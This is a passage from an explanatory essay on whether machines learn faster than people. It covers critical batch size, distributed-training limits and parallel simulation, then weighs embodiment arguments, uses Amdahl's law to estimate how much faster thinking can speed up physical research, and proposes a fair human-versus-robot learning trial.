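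A sentence can also change a listener's behavior by far more than a hundred bits. Someone who knows a town well and hears that its main bridge is closed can replan every journey that crosses it. People also collect experience in parallel. Thousands of scientists run different experiments and can read each other's results, though each reader has to learn them separately.

The comparison of learning procedures is weaker than the comparison of bandwidth, because Hinton compares backpropagation with procedures that researchers have found for analog hardware, and nobody knows exactly what procedure the brain uses. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than language models train on, so the brain's procedure may well get more from each example, though teaching and inborn structure could also explain part of the difference.

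A finished AI model can be copied far faster than a school can teach a person. A trillion weights of one byte each can cross a link of 100 gigabits a second in 80 seconds, and the receiving machine can then do whatever the original could. But when many copies are used to train one model, each extra copy contributes less than the one before.

### The critical batch size

A *batch* is the set of examples that a model processes before each update. The model uses the batch to estimate which change in its weights would reduce its errors over all possible examples, much as a pollster uses a sample to estimate how a country will vote. A larger sample improves both estimates, but the gains shrink as the sample grows. Polling a hundred voters instead of ten makes a poll much more accurate, while polling ten million instead of one million hardly changes the result.

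McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this idea into a formula. If B is the number of examples in a batch, one update achieves this much:

progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + Bcrit ÷ B)

Bcrit is the *critical batch size*. Doubling the batch size B almost doubles the progress of each update when B is much smaller than Bcrit, but adds almost nothing when B is much larger.

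If each update makes less progress, the model needs proportionally more of them:

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + Bcrit ÷ B)

The number of examples is the number of updates times B. Multiplying out gives minimum updates × (B + Bcrit). With very small batches, this falls to minimum updates × Bcrit, which is therefore the minimum number of examples. So:

examples needed = minimum examples × (1 + B ÷ Bcrit)

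| Batch size | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bcrit ÷ 9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| Bcrit | 2 | 2 |
| 9 × Bcrit | 1.11 | 10 |
| 99 × Bcrit | 1.01 | 100 |

Suppose a model needs at least 100,000 updates, and each update takes one second. With a batch of Bcrit, training takes 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. With nine times as many machines and a batch of 9 × Bcrit, it takes 1.3 days. That is only 1.8 times faster, and it uses five times as many examples. Adding more machines can't bring the time below 1.2 days, which is how long 100,000 updates take.

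Parallel hardware therefore lets a system learn in less time, but the system needs more training examples to reach the same performance. The increase is small below the critical batch size and grows quickly above it.

McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a simple network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers to over 10 million observations for a system that played the team game Dota 2. They suggest that harder tasks allow larger batches because their examples have less in common. The critical size also tends to grow during training, often tenfold or more. Batches of several thousand time steps had already proved effective for simple Atari games, so a thousand copies of a game could plausibly train one program efficiently, with each copy adding a few time steps to every batch.

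The formula makes strong assumptions. It treats the best next update as the best route overall, and it describes progress on the training examples, not on new ones. It still fitted most of the training runs well.

### Larger batches for language models

Newer measurements suggest that language models can use very large batches. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models with 1 and 7 billion weights and continued training each from the same point with several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch size that gave almost the same loss, a measure of prediction error, as smaller batches after two billion more tokens. This limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens per batch. McCandlish's team had estimated the limit from how much weight updates vary between examples, a shortcut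 that gave results several orders of magnitude too low.

Merrill and colleagues then trained a model with 1 billion weights, starting with small batches and doubling their size twice. It needed 43 per cent fewer updates than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens performed almost as well when its batch size grew from about 256,000 tokens to 2 million, which cut the number of updates to an eighth.

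The useful batch size also grows with the amount of training text, but more slowly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses this formula from earlier measurements by Zhang and colleagues, where D is the total number of training tokens:

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

For a trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 10 million tokens and 100,000 updates. For ten trillion, it gives 30 million tokens and about 340,000 updates. With ten times as much text, a single machine would take ten times as long, but a company that could add machines freely would take only about 3.4 times as long. These are rough estimates, since the largest run in that study used only 152 billion tokens. The definitions of "critical" also differ. At McCandlish's critical size, a model needs twice the minimum number of examples, while Merrill's team looked for the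 point where a larger batch first does noticeable harm.

### Waiting for the other machines

Copies can't start the next batch until they have exchanged their changes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that with many machines, each has to receive about two numbers per weight for every update. The exchange therefore takes at least:

time per exchange ≈ 2 × size of the weight changes ÷ network speed

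*Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) describes a case with 32 machines on a fast Wi-Fi network. The model has 1.3 billion weights, so each set of changes takes up 2.6 gigabytes, and the network carries 2.875 gigabytes a second. Exchanging the changes takes about 1.8 seconds, while calculating each update takes 0.44 seconds. Unless the machines can do both at once, they are idle about four fifths of the time.

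The machines can instead train separately and synchronise only once every 100 updates. One method, tested in a simulation of this network, did this and also had each machine train only part of the model. It reached a comparable loss about twice as fast as ordinary data parallelism, but again needed more training tokens.

Data centres have much faster networks. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* reports about 80 per cent efficiency when scaling from 32 GPUs to 4,096, so 128 times as many GPUs made training roughly a hundred times faster. Distance need not be a serious obstacle either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that 23 sites on a fibre network 4,800 kilometres long could train one model together. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel that far through glass, while each training update lasts several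 seconds.

A harder limit comes from the order of the calculations. Each update requires a pass forward through every layer of the model and then back again, and the next update can't start until the previous one has finished. More GPUs can shorten the work within a layer, but they can't remove these sequential steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with 2024 technology, three-month training runs would begin to lose efficiency at about 10²⁸ FLOP and become impossible above about 10³¹ FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 probably used somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so even the lower limit may be up to a hundred times higher. Larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, would raise both limits.

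### Why training still takes months

Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft data centre had enough computing power for 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. GPT-4's original training run took 90 to 100 days. The monthly figure measures throughput, so it does not mean that the data centre could train a single GPT-4 in 1.3 days. To do that, copies of the model would have to use all the hardware efficiently on one run, which might require too large a batch.

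Companies have mostly used better hardware to train larger models on more data, rather than to finish training sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. A company could now train last year's model much faster, but the best new models still take months to train.

A shortage of new text could make training even slower. Companies can train a model on the same text many times, but it begins to memorise the text if they repeat it too often. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained small models repeatedly on a fixed collection of a billion tokens. The best batch size was about 260,000 tokens, an eighth of the largest she tried. The errors in small batches seem to help, probably by making it harder for the model to memorise details. McCandlish's formula accounts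 only for the harm these errors do.

In one of Min's comparisons, the extra GPUs were used to enlarge the batch. A large batch on 64 GPUs gave a better model than a small batch on 16 GPUs when time was short, but a worse one when there was four times as long to train.

Min also estimated how long a model with 70 billion weights would take to learn nearly everything it could from ten trillion tokens. The model would go through the text about 214 times in 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds each, those updates would take 22.6 years on 6,144 GPUs. Spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs might make training up to 3.75 times faster, but it would still take about six years. Min calls the example illustrative, and it involves over 3,000 times as much text as her largest experiment. If the estimate is even roughly right, getting the most out of limited experience takes a long sequence of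 small updates that parallel hardware can do little to shorten.

### Thousands of simulated bodies

A robot learning to walk can't practise faster than its legs can move. In a simulator, one GPU can calculate the movements of thousands of virtual bodies at once. At normal speed, 2,048 of them together gather 5.6 years of practice in a day. The training program combines data from all of them in each update, so the critical batch size limits this method too. That limit can be high; for example, OpenAI's Dota 2 system learned from tens of thousands of games running at the same time.

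Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested whether this makes up for wasteful learning. They compared three reinforcement-learning methods on 18 simulated tasks, such as walking or spinning an object with a finger:

- PPO learns from what its current strategy has just done, then discards that experience and collects more.
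- SAC keeps a large store of past experience and learns from it repeatedly.
- TD-MPC2 learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan.

SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer actions than PPO to reach strong performance. But PPO trained in 2,048 simulations at once, while the other two used one each, and PPO often performed well in less time. On the finger-spinning task, PPO was clearly behind after the same number of actions but clearly ahead after the same amount of time.

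Hamed and colleagues used each method in its usual form, so the comparison was not equal. They note that others have begun to run SAC in many simulations at once. A parallel version of SAC might beat PPO on both measures. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that enough parallel practice can outweigh poor sample efficiency. It took place entirely in simulation, so it doesn't show how well the skills would work on a physical robot.

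### Copies in use

Thousands of copies of a chatbot may be answering questions at the same moment, but they usually don't learn from one another, because their weights are fixed during inference. If a customer corrects one copy's mistake about a tax form, another customer may get the same mistake a minute later. Running more copies gets more work done without adding to what the model has learned. Hinton's exchange of a trillion bits happens between copies that are still being trained.

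A model in use can still draw on new information while that information is in its context. The agents that played the ARC-AGI-3 games with Schema and Tycho learned in this way. They wrote programs that captured what they learned about a game, while the weights of the underlying models stayed the same. Another copy of the model could load such a program and start with the rules already worked out. The program would carry more information than a sentence but much less than a set of weights. A program of 10,000 characters contains at most about 80,000 bits.

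Lasting changes mostly come with a new version of the model. Anthropic, for example, released several versions of Claude Opus between February and July 2026. If a company adds lessons from everyday use to its training data, every copy of the next version benefits at once, but this may happen months after a user first points out a problem.

Models don't learn continuously from their users partly because training takes more computation and memory than running the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it. Training also often needs 4 to 10 times as much memory as the model itself, according to *The Life of a Token*. If each user had a separately trained set of weights, a chip could no longer serve many users each time it read the weights from memory. If all users shared one set, false or private information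 from one user could affect the answers others received. New training can also damage older skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

Small networks can avoid some of these problems. CompressARC, for example, trains from scratch on every puzzle, so it has no earlier skills to lose. Nobody could retrain a model with a trillion weights from scratch for every question.

Hinton expects that models could also learn a great deal without new experience. Fortune (2026) reports his view that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and then use the contradiction as a training signal. If that works well, faster hardware would help more directly, because the model could learn as fast as it could reason. But a contradiction means only that at least one belief is wrong. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can often help find the mistake.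 If a model has two conflicting beliefs about how a cup will fall, it may have to wait for a physical test.

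## Whether only experiments with embodied systems can test the claim

Some claims about how fast machines learn need physical trials, and others don't. Nobody can find out how quickly a robot learns to clear a table without giving it a table, so step 5 of the argument, from results on a computer to results in the physical world, needs evidence of its own. A stronger view is that nothing short of trials with embodied systems can settle the question, even for abstract subjects. It rests on four premises:

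- (a) Understanding shows itself in action on the world.
- (b) A system trained on human text borrows human understanding, so its speed is partly ours.
- (c) The physical world sets the pace of learning about it.
- (d) A simulator contains only the physics its makers put in.

Different people have defended these premises, mostly while arguing about something other than speed. Each premise is partly right, but even together they don't support the strong view.

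### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never connects the character for "horse" with an actual horse. Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning through the senses, a link he called *grounding*. Other words can then be defined using the grounded ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes", and can recognise one the first time she sees it.

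Perhaps only a few words need grounding of their own. Harnad and his co-workers later traced which words in a dictionary define which others, and reported in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016) that about 1 per cent of the words are enough to define all the rest. That would be about 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000. Definitions give only limited knowledge, since looking up "helicopter" doesn't teach anyone to fly one, but the result suggests that a system with a little sensory experience could learn a great deal by reading.

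This kind of grounding needs senses, which a camera can supply without arms or legs. But Harnad proposed a "Total Turing Test", in which a machine must hold a conversation and also handle objects and move among them as people do. He suspected that without those physical abilities, no machine could pass even the typed conversation test for long.

Language models have since done better at typed conversation than Harnad expected. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, the judges chose it as the person 73 per cent of the time. Five minutes is a much easier test than the conversation Harnad had in mind, which could last a lifetime, but the result shows that convincing talk doesn't require a body.

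### Bodies that do some of the work

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more practical case for premise (a). He built robots with no central map of their surroundings. Their control was split into layers, each of which linked sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2018) quotes his 1991 conclusion that it was better "to use the world as its own model". A robot that can look at a doorway at any time doesn't need to remember where the doorway is.

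A well-designed body can also replace some of the computing. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope with no motors, sensors or computer. Its legs swing like pendulums, and their length and weight regulate its gait in place of a controller. A similar machine with small motors walked on level ground using about as much mechanical energy, for its weight, as a person. Honda's Asimo robot, which planned and enforced the movement of every joint, used almost 30 times as much.

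Another of their examples is a gripper made from a bag of ground coffee. The bag settles around an object, a pump removes the air, and the grains lock into place. It can grip things of many shapes without sensing what shape they are.

Moving a body can also generate information that is hard to get by watching. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a four-legged robot called Puppy that sent random commands to its motors. Researchers measured how well each command predicted later readings from each sensor. Each motor's commands best predicted readings from its own hip joint, and less strongly predicted those from the knee and foot of the same leg, so researchers could infer the layout of the body from the data. When the robot turned or bounded instead of moving at random, the pattern of predictions changed.

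These experiments are good evidence about walking and gripping, but much weaker support for the 2018 work's claim that embodiment is "constitutive for any form of cognition". Hoffmann and Pfeifer's earlier work did not extend to planning, abstract reasoning or language. They also recognise that machines that only react to the present can't learn from experience or predict what will happen next. A robot can't sense a future event, such as next week's delivery.

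Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that physical movement is not a special source of knowledge. In their view, a robot that acts on the world can choose some of its data, which may make it learn more efficiently, but a program without a body could work out the same causes and effects from enough relevant observations.

Whether that is right depends on what the observations include. A program that is given only barometer readings and weather records might infer that a falling needle causes storms. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger will see that the sky stays clear. But a program could also learn that the needle doesn't cause storms from recordings of people pushing it, so the learner doesn't have to act as long as someone else does.

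Beaulieu and Kriegman also think that most robots are embodied only in a shallow sense. A living body grows, repairs itself and can develop new senses, and it dies if it fails to keep itself going. A phone with a flat battery works again once someone charges it. They therefore suggest that a program with no means of moving through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. If they are right, putting a language model in a robot wouldn't give it what the defenders of premise (a) admire in animals. The robot could still provide a good test of physical skill, whether or not it is truly embodied.

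### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for premise (b) in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders.

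The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, the octopus can congratulate her without knowing what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help her because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got useless answers. Current models can give sensible advice about bears. The example might have led readers to rule out such progress, but this progress doesn't refute premise (b), because the models learned from advice written by people who knew about bears.

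AI systems' use of human discoveries makes their learning speed hard to compare with ours. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria, and it took until the early 1940s for other scientists to turn penicillin into a widely useful medicine. A language model can process a sentence about the discovery in a fraction of a second, but these times measure different tasks, because the scientists had to do the research that the model only reads about.

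Medical students also learn about penicillin by reading, and that counts as learning. The model does absorb what people have already written faster than humans do. Premise (b) matters when someone uses that speed to predict how fast the model would have made the discovery.

Testers don't need to give a system a body to find out how it learns things nobody has written down. They can invent a world with unfamiliar rules, as in ARC-AGI-3, or provide new measurements from a telescope. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated planets had read no human text. It failed to learn the law of gravity, but the test still showed what it could learn from data alone.

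### Colour without sight

People born blind offer a rare chance to study how much someone can learn from language about something they have never perceived. John Locke and other early empiricist philosophers thought such people could memorise facts about colour but never understand it.

Judy Kim and colleagues tested what blind people know about how animals look in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019). They asked 20 people blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour and to rank them by size. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed, except about colour.

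This was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe. If blind people had mainly memorised descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

A second study, *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), distinguished knowing what colour things are from understanding why they are that colour. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. The groups also made similar judgments about objects they had never heard of and gave similar explanations. A banana's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, and a stop sign's colour has a purpose, while a car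 can be whatever colour the buyer likes.

Language models trained only on text can also learn some of the structure of colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how language models represent colour words with how people see the colours. The two corresponded to a significant degree, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

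The evidence from blindness only partly answers premise (b). Blind people can still hear and touch, and they have spent years feeling the sun and handling fruit. Their knowledge of colour shows that language can fill in for one missing sense, but nobody has tested a person who lacked them all. The evidence also concerns the kind of understanding a person can explain in words. For example, a blind person may understand why bananas are yellow but can't sort ripe ones from green ones by sight.

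### Thinkism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he criticised a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out within hours how to design proteins and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later in the scenario, the AI receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines.

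Kelly argued that a faster thinker can't speed up a living cell, and that experiments on ageing take months or years however quickly someone plans them. He said that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He thought a useful AI had to be "embodied in the world", meaning it had to build prototypes, run experiments and see some of them fail. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he said people overrate intelligence partly because clever people credit their own success to it. Kelly (2017) later repeated that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

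One part of the scenario has come closer to reality than his essay might suggest. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can predict the shapes of many proteins within minutes, where a laboratory might need months or years for one. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over some fifty years. Existing data therefore contained a great deal of knowledge that a program could extract, but laboratories had to do the experiments first.

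The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins reached a similar conclusion from his theory of the brain. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that the brain learns models of things by noticing how sensations change as the body moves. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of a new house, which people learn by walking from room to room and opening the doors. Before touching an unfamiliar bottle, someone with a good model expects the cap to turn one way. If it turns the other way, she is surprised and learns where her model is wrong.

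*Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, a summary of an earlier interview, reports that Hawkins expected machines to think faster than people and remember more. But he rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion. His reason, quoted by erin-online in *atb and the minecraft problem*, was that new ideas and skills, with few exceptions, require "physically interacting with the world". For example, he thought a helicopter pilot could learn how small movements of the controls change the flight only through practice. He applied the same reasoning to science. According to Shortform's summary, he thought an AI could gain knowledge no faster than physical research allows.

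The helicopter example works better for the first learner than for later ones, because once one machine has practised enough, engineers can copy its weights into other helicopters of the same design. Hawkins also granted on the podcast that people can learn some things from books. His argument limits how fast anyone can acquire new physical knowledge, but it is weaker as a limit on how fast that knowledge can spread.

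In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a more optimistic estimate. He imagined millions of AI systems, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, but expected progress in biology to speed up only about tenfold, so that the discoveries of the next 50 to 100 years would arrive in 5 to 10. Experiments on cells and animals would still take time, as would clinical trials, and some of the necessary data would not exist yet. In a footnote quoted in *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, an online discussion of the essay, he added that AI will keep getting smarter quickly but that "non-intelligence factors" will eventually limit its effect.

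### How much time a faster mind saves

A formula from computer engineering makes premise (c) more exact. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to a project that combines thinking with physical work.

Suppose the project takes one unit of time, and a share p of that is thinking. The remaining share, 1 − p, is physical work. If a machine thinks s times as fast, the thinking takes p ÷ s, while the physical work takes as long as before:

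new time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

A team might spend ten months developing an outdoor paint, with nine months of thinking and one month of testing samples in the rain. A mind a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under seven hours, but the samples would still have to stay in the rain for a month. The project would take 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of the original time, so it would end about 10 times sooner. If thinking had been only half of the project, the project would take 0.5 + 0.0005 = 0.5005 of the original time and end only about twice as soon.

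| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In the first row, where half the work is physical, a machine that thinks ten times as fast already gets most of the possible benefit. One that thinks a hundred times as fast saves only another 9 per cent of the time that remains. For the same reason, the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol speeds up whole tasks by less than it speeds up writing.

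Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of physical work stays the same and that nobody can think while waiting for it. Real projects often break both assumptions. It is also hard to estimate how much of a scientist's year is spent thinking, so the law is more useful for showing how physical work limits the speedup than for predicting when a discovery will happen.

### Getting more from each experiment

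Those who expect faster progress mostly attack the assumption that the physical work is fixed. If better planning makes that part q times shorter, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ q + p ÷ s)

If half of a project is physical work and the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the whole project goes about 2 times faster. Cutting the physical work to a fifth of its original amount raises that to about 10. Amodei's tenfold estimate would therefore fit a field that is half laboratory work, as well as one that is nine tenths thinking, if AI systems could get the same results from a fifth as much laboratory work.

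Better-chosen experiments can save that much or more. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples, exactly one of which contains a virus, and a test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 days on average. A technician could instead mix drops from half of the samples and test the mixture, which shows which half contains the virus. By repeating this with the remaining half each day, she can find the sample in ten days.

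The technician can do better still by running the tests in parallel. She gives each sample a ten-digit binary label, then makes one mixture for each digit position, using a drop of every sample that has a one in that position. If the first and third mixtures test positive and the others negative, the infected sample is number 1010000000. Because all ten tests run at the same time, she has the answer in one day. Thinking about how to arrange the tests saved her days, but no amount of thinking would have made the test itself take less than a day.

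Engineering can shorten other delays. Wheat breeders can test thousands of plants side by side, but each generation has to grow before the next can begin. In *Speed Breeding Is a Powerful Tool to Accelerate Crop Research and Breeding* (2018), Amy Watson and colleagues used long hours of artificial light to grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year, instead of the two or three possible in an ordinary glasshouse. This two- or threefold gain is still far smaller than a processor's speed advantage over a neuron.

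One reader of Amodei's essay, in *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, expected larger gains, because AIs might extract far more information from the same observations than people do, and human-like robots could make experiments at least ten times faster than human hands can. The tenfold figure seems plausible for pipetting but not for a drug trial in which patients must take a pill for five years. More robots also don't help much when an experiment depends on the result of the one before, as it often does.

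A modest form of premise (c) therefore holds. Physical processes set a minimum time for some kinds of learning, but people rarely work near that minimum, so a faster and better planner could save a lot of time.

### What a simulator leaves out

Engineers can simulate physical processes instead of waiting for them to happen, unless premise (d) rules this out. The premise is true of most simulators in a narrow sense, since their makers write the equations, but the makers may not know what follows from those equations.

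In the 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam used a program written by Mary Tsingou to simulate a row of weights joined by springs whose force was not quite proportional to how far they were stretched. They started the row moving in one simple wave and expected the energy to spread gradually into many kinds of vibration. Instead, after a while almost all of it returned to the original wave. The simulation used only the ordinary laws of motion and a formula for the springs, yet it taught them something new about how such a system behaves.

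A simulator can't show that its own equations are wrong. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law of gravity predicted. The modern figure for the discrepancy is 43 seconds of arc a century, or about an eightieth of a degree. A simulation of the solar system based on Newton's law could have run for a billion simulated years without revealing the discrepancy. Astronomers found it by comparing calculations with observations, and Einstein explained it in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

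The Mercury case supports premise (d) but counts against the strong view. For many questions about the physical world, a learner needs measurements more than a body. The astronomers needed physical data, but they couldn't push the planet and didn't need to. A program given the same telescope observations would have had the same chance to notice the mistake.

Engineers can also train a neural network on videos or sensor recordings and use it as a simulator, called a *world model*. They don't write the physics into it, so premise (d) doesn't strictly apply, but a similar limit does because the network learns only from the recordings. If no recording shows a wet cup slipping out of a hand, the network's predictions about wet cups may be wrong.

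### Games and mathematics

The clearest counterexamples to the strong view come from subjects that need no body. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (2018), by David Silver and colleagues, describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. After about four hours of training, it played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

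AlphaZero had seen no human games, so premise (b) doesn't apply, and it did not have to wait for any physical event. It learned chess in much less time than any person but played far more games to do so. In nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

Premise (d) doesn't apply to chess either, because the rules define the whole game and a simulation can include all of them. AlphaZero is therefore a complete test of how fast a machine can learn chess, but its results are a poor guide to how fast a machine could learn to pick up a chess piece.

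Defenders of the strong view have a harder time dismissing mathematics, since it demands long chains of original reasoning. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best model scored about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

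Those two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, after errors turned up in 42 per cent of problems across all of FrontierMath. A model that solves a faulty problem correctly may get no credit, so the corrections could explain part of the rise, but hardly most of it.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement means what the manuscript claims. The other manuscripts have no such check, and some make prominent claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by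 a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these unchecked manuscripts could contain errors, so it would be premature to count all 722 as discoveries.

Checking a proof doesn't require a robot, even if mathematics itself comes from the body, as some philosophers and psychologists would say. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people build ideas such as number and set out of bodily experiences like collecting objects and putting them in containers. They may be right about where the ideas came from, and a model trained on human mathematics would then have learned those ideas from people, along with everything else.

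The test scores and manuscripts don't measure speed directly, because they don't record how long people would have taken to do the same work. Someone could measure it by timing mathematicians and a model on the same new problems. A physical experiment wouldn't make that comparison more accurate, so the strong view is false.

### Whether a simulated body is enough

A simulated body lets a system choose its actions and learn from their results, which is part of what premise (a) requires. Some defenders of embodiment would accept a simulated body. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, Hawkins defined embodiment as using movement to learn about the world. erin-online reports that he would count a program that "moves" around the internet by clicking links as embodied. By that definition, ARC-AGI-3 already tests an embodied skill, although the player has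 only a grid and a few keys.

Simulated bodies also remove the delay described in premise (c), so a system can learn faster. erin-online considered Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks, as a place for an AI to learn like a person, but it ran too slowly. The AI's education might take years unless its world could run dozens or hundreds of times faster. The weakness of this approach is that a system that learns to stack blocks in a world sped up a hundred times has learned in conditions that no physical robot will ever have.

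A simulated body is enough to test how well a system explores, forms theories and corrects them, and to compare two learners on the simulated task. It can't establish how long a robot would take to learn the physical version, because the robot would also have to learn how the world differs from the simulator.

### A fair trial

A narrower version of the strong view remains, and it is hard to dispute. Testing how fast a machine learns to act in the physical world requires a physical trial, with a body. But such a trial can still be unfair if the machine has already practiced a similar task for a thousand hours, or if the person has better hands than the machine.

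A trial could have people and robots learn to open a box with six unfamiliar latches. Both groups would get the same box, instructions and target, such as opening it within a minute in nine attempts out of ten. The testers would set the target before anyone starts, so that they can't choose one afterwards to suit the results.

Prior exposure is the hardest thing to make equal. The testers can design the latches after the model's training data ends and keep pictures of them off the internet. They can also make some latches defy convention, such as by loosening when turned clockwise. But an adult has spent decades handling lids and locks, and the robot may have practised on a million simulated ones. No trial can cancel out those histories, but the testers can report them, exclude locksmiths, and count only experience gained after the trial starts.

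They then need to record at least four things for each learner. Suppose a person competes with ten robots that share what they learn, and the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | One person | Ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, added up | 20 | 400 |
| Calendar time | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time spent with a box, added up | 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| Energy | 0.07 kWh | 4.3 kWh |

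The robots take less calendar time, but the person needs a twentieth as many attempts and about a sixtieth of the energy, assuming she uses 100 watts, each robot uses 300, and the robots share eight 700-watt chips. Either could be described as the faster learner, depending on the measure. The report should also include the energy for the robots' earlier training, on a separate line, and any help from people who reset the boxes or showed the robots what to do.

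A third group, in which people operate the same robots by remote control and see only what the robots' cameras show, would help to separate slow learning from the limits of the robots' hardware. If these people need 200 attempts where someone using their bare hands needs 20, most of the robots' disadvantage comes from their grippers and cameras rather than from the way they learn.

To test understanding as well as skill, the testers can give each learner a second box that looks different but works on the same principle. They can also ask each learner to predict what will happen if someone removes a particular spring. A learner that has only memorised a sequence of movements should do badly on both tests.

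The testers could also vary how quickly the box responds. In one version, each latch might take a minute to release, so nobody could try more than 60 latches an hour on a single box. A mind a thousand times faster would then gain only from what it could work out while waiting. Comparing its results on the two versions would show how much of its speed advantage remains when the mechanism is slow.

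## What experiments with learning robots have found

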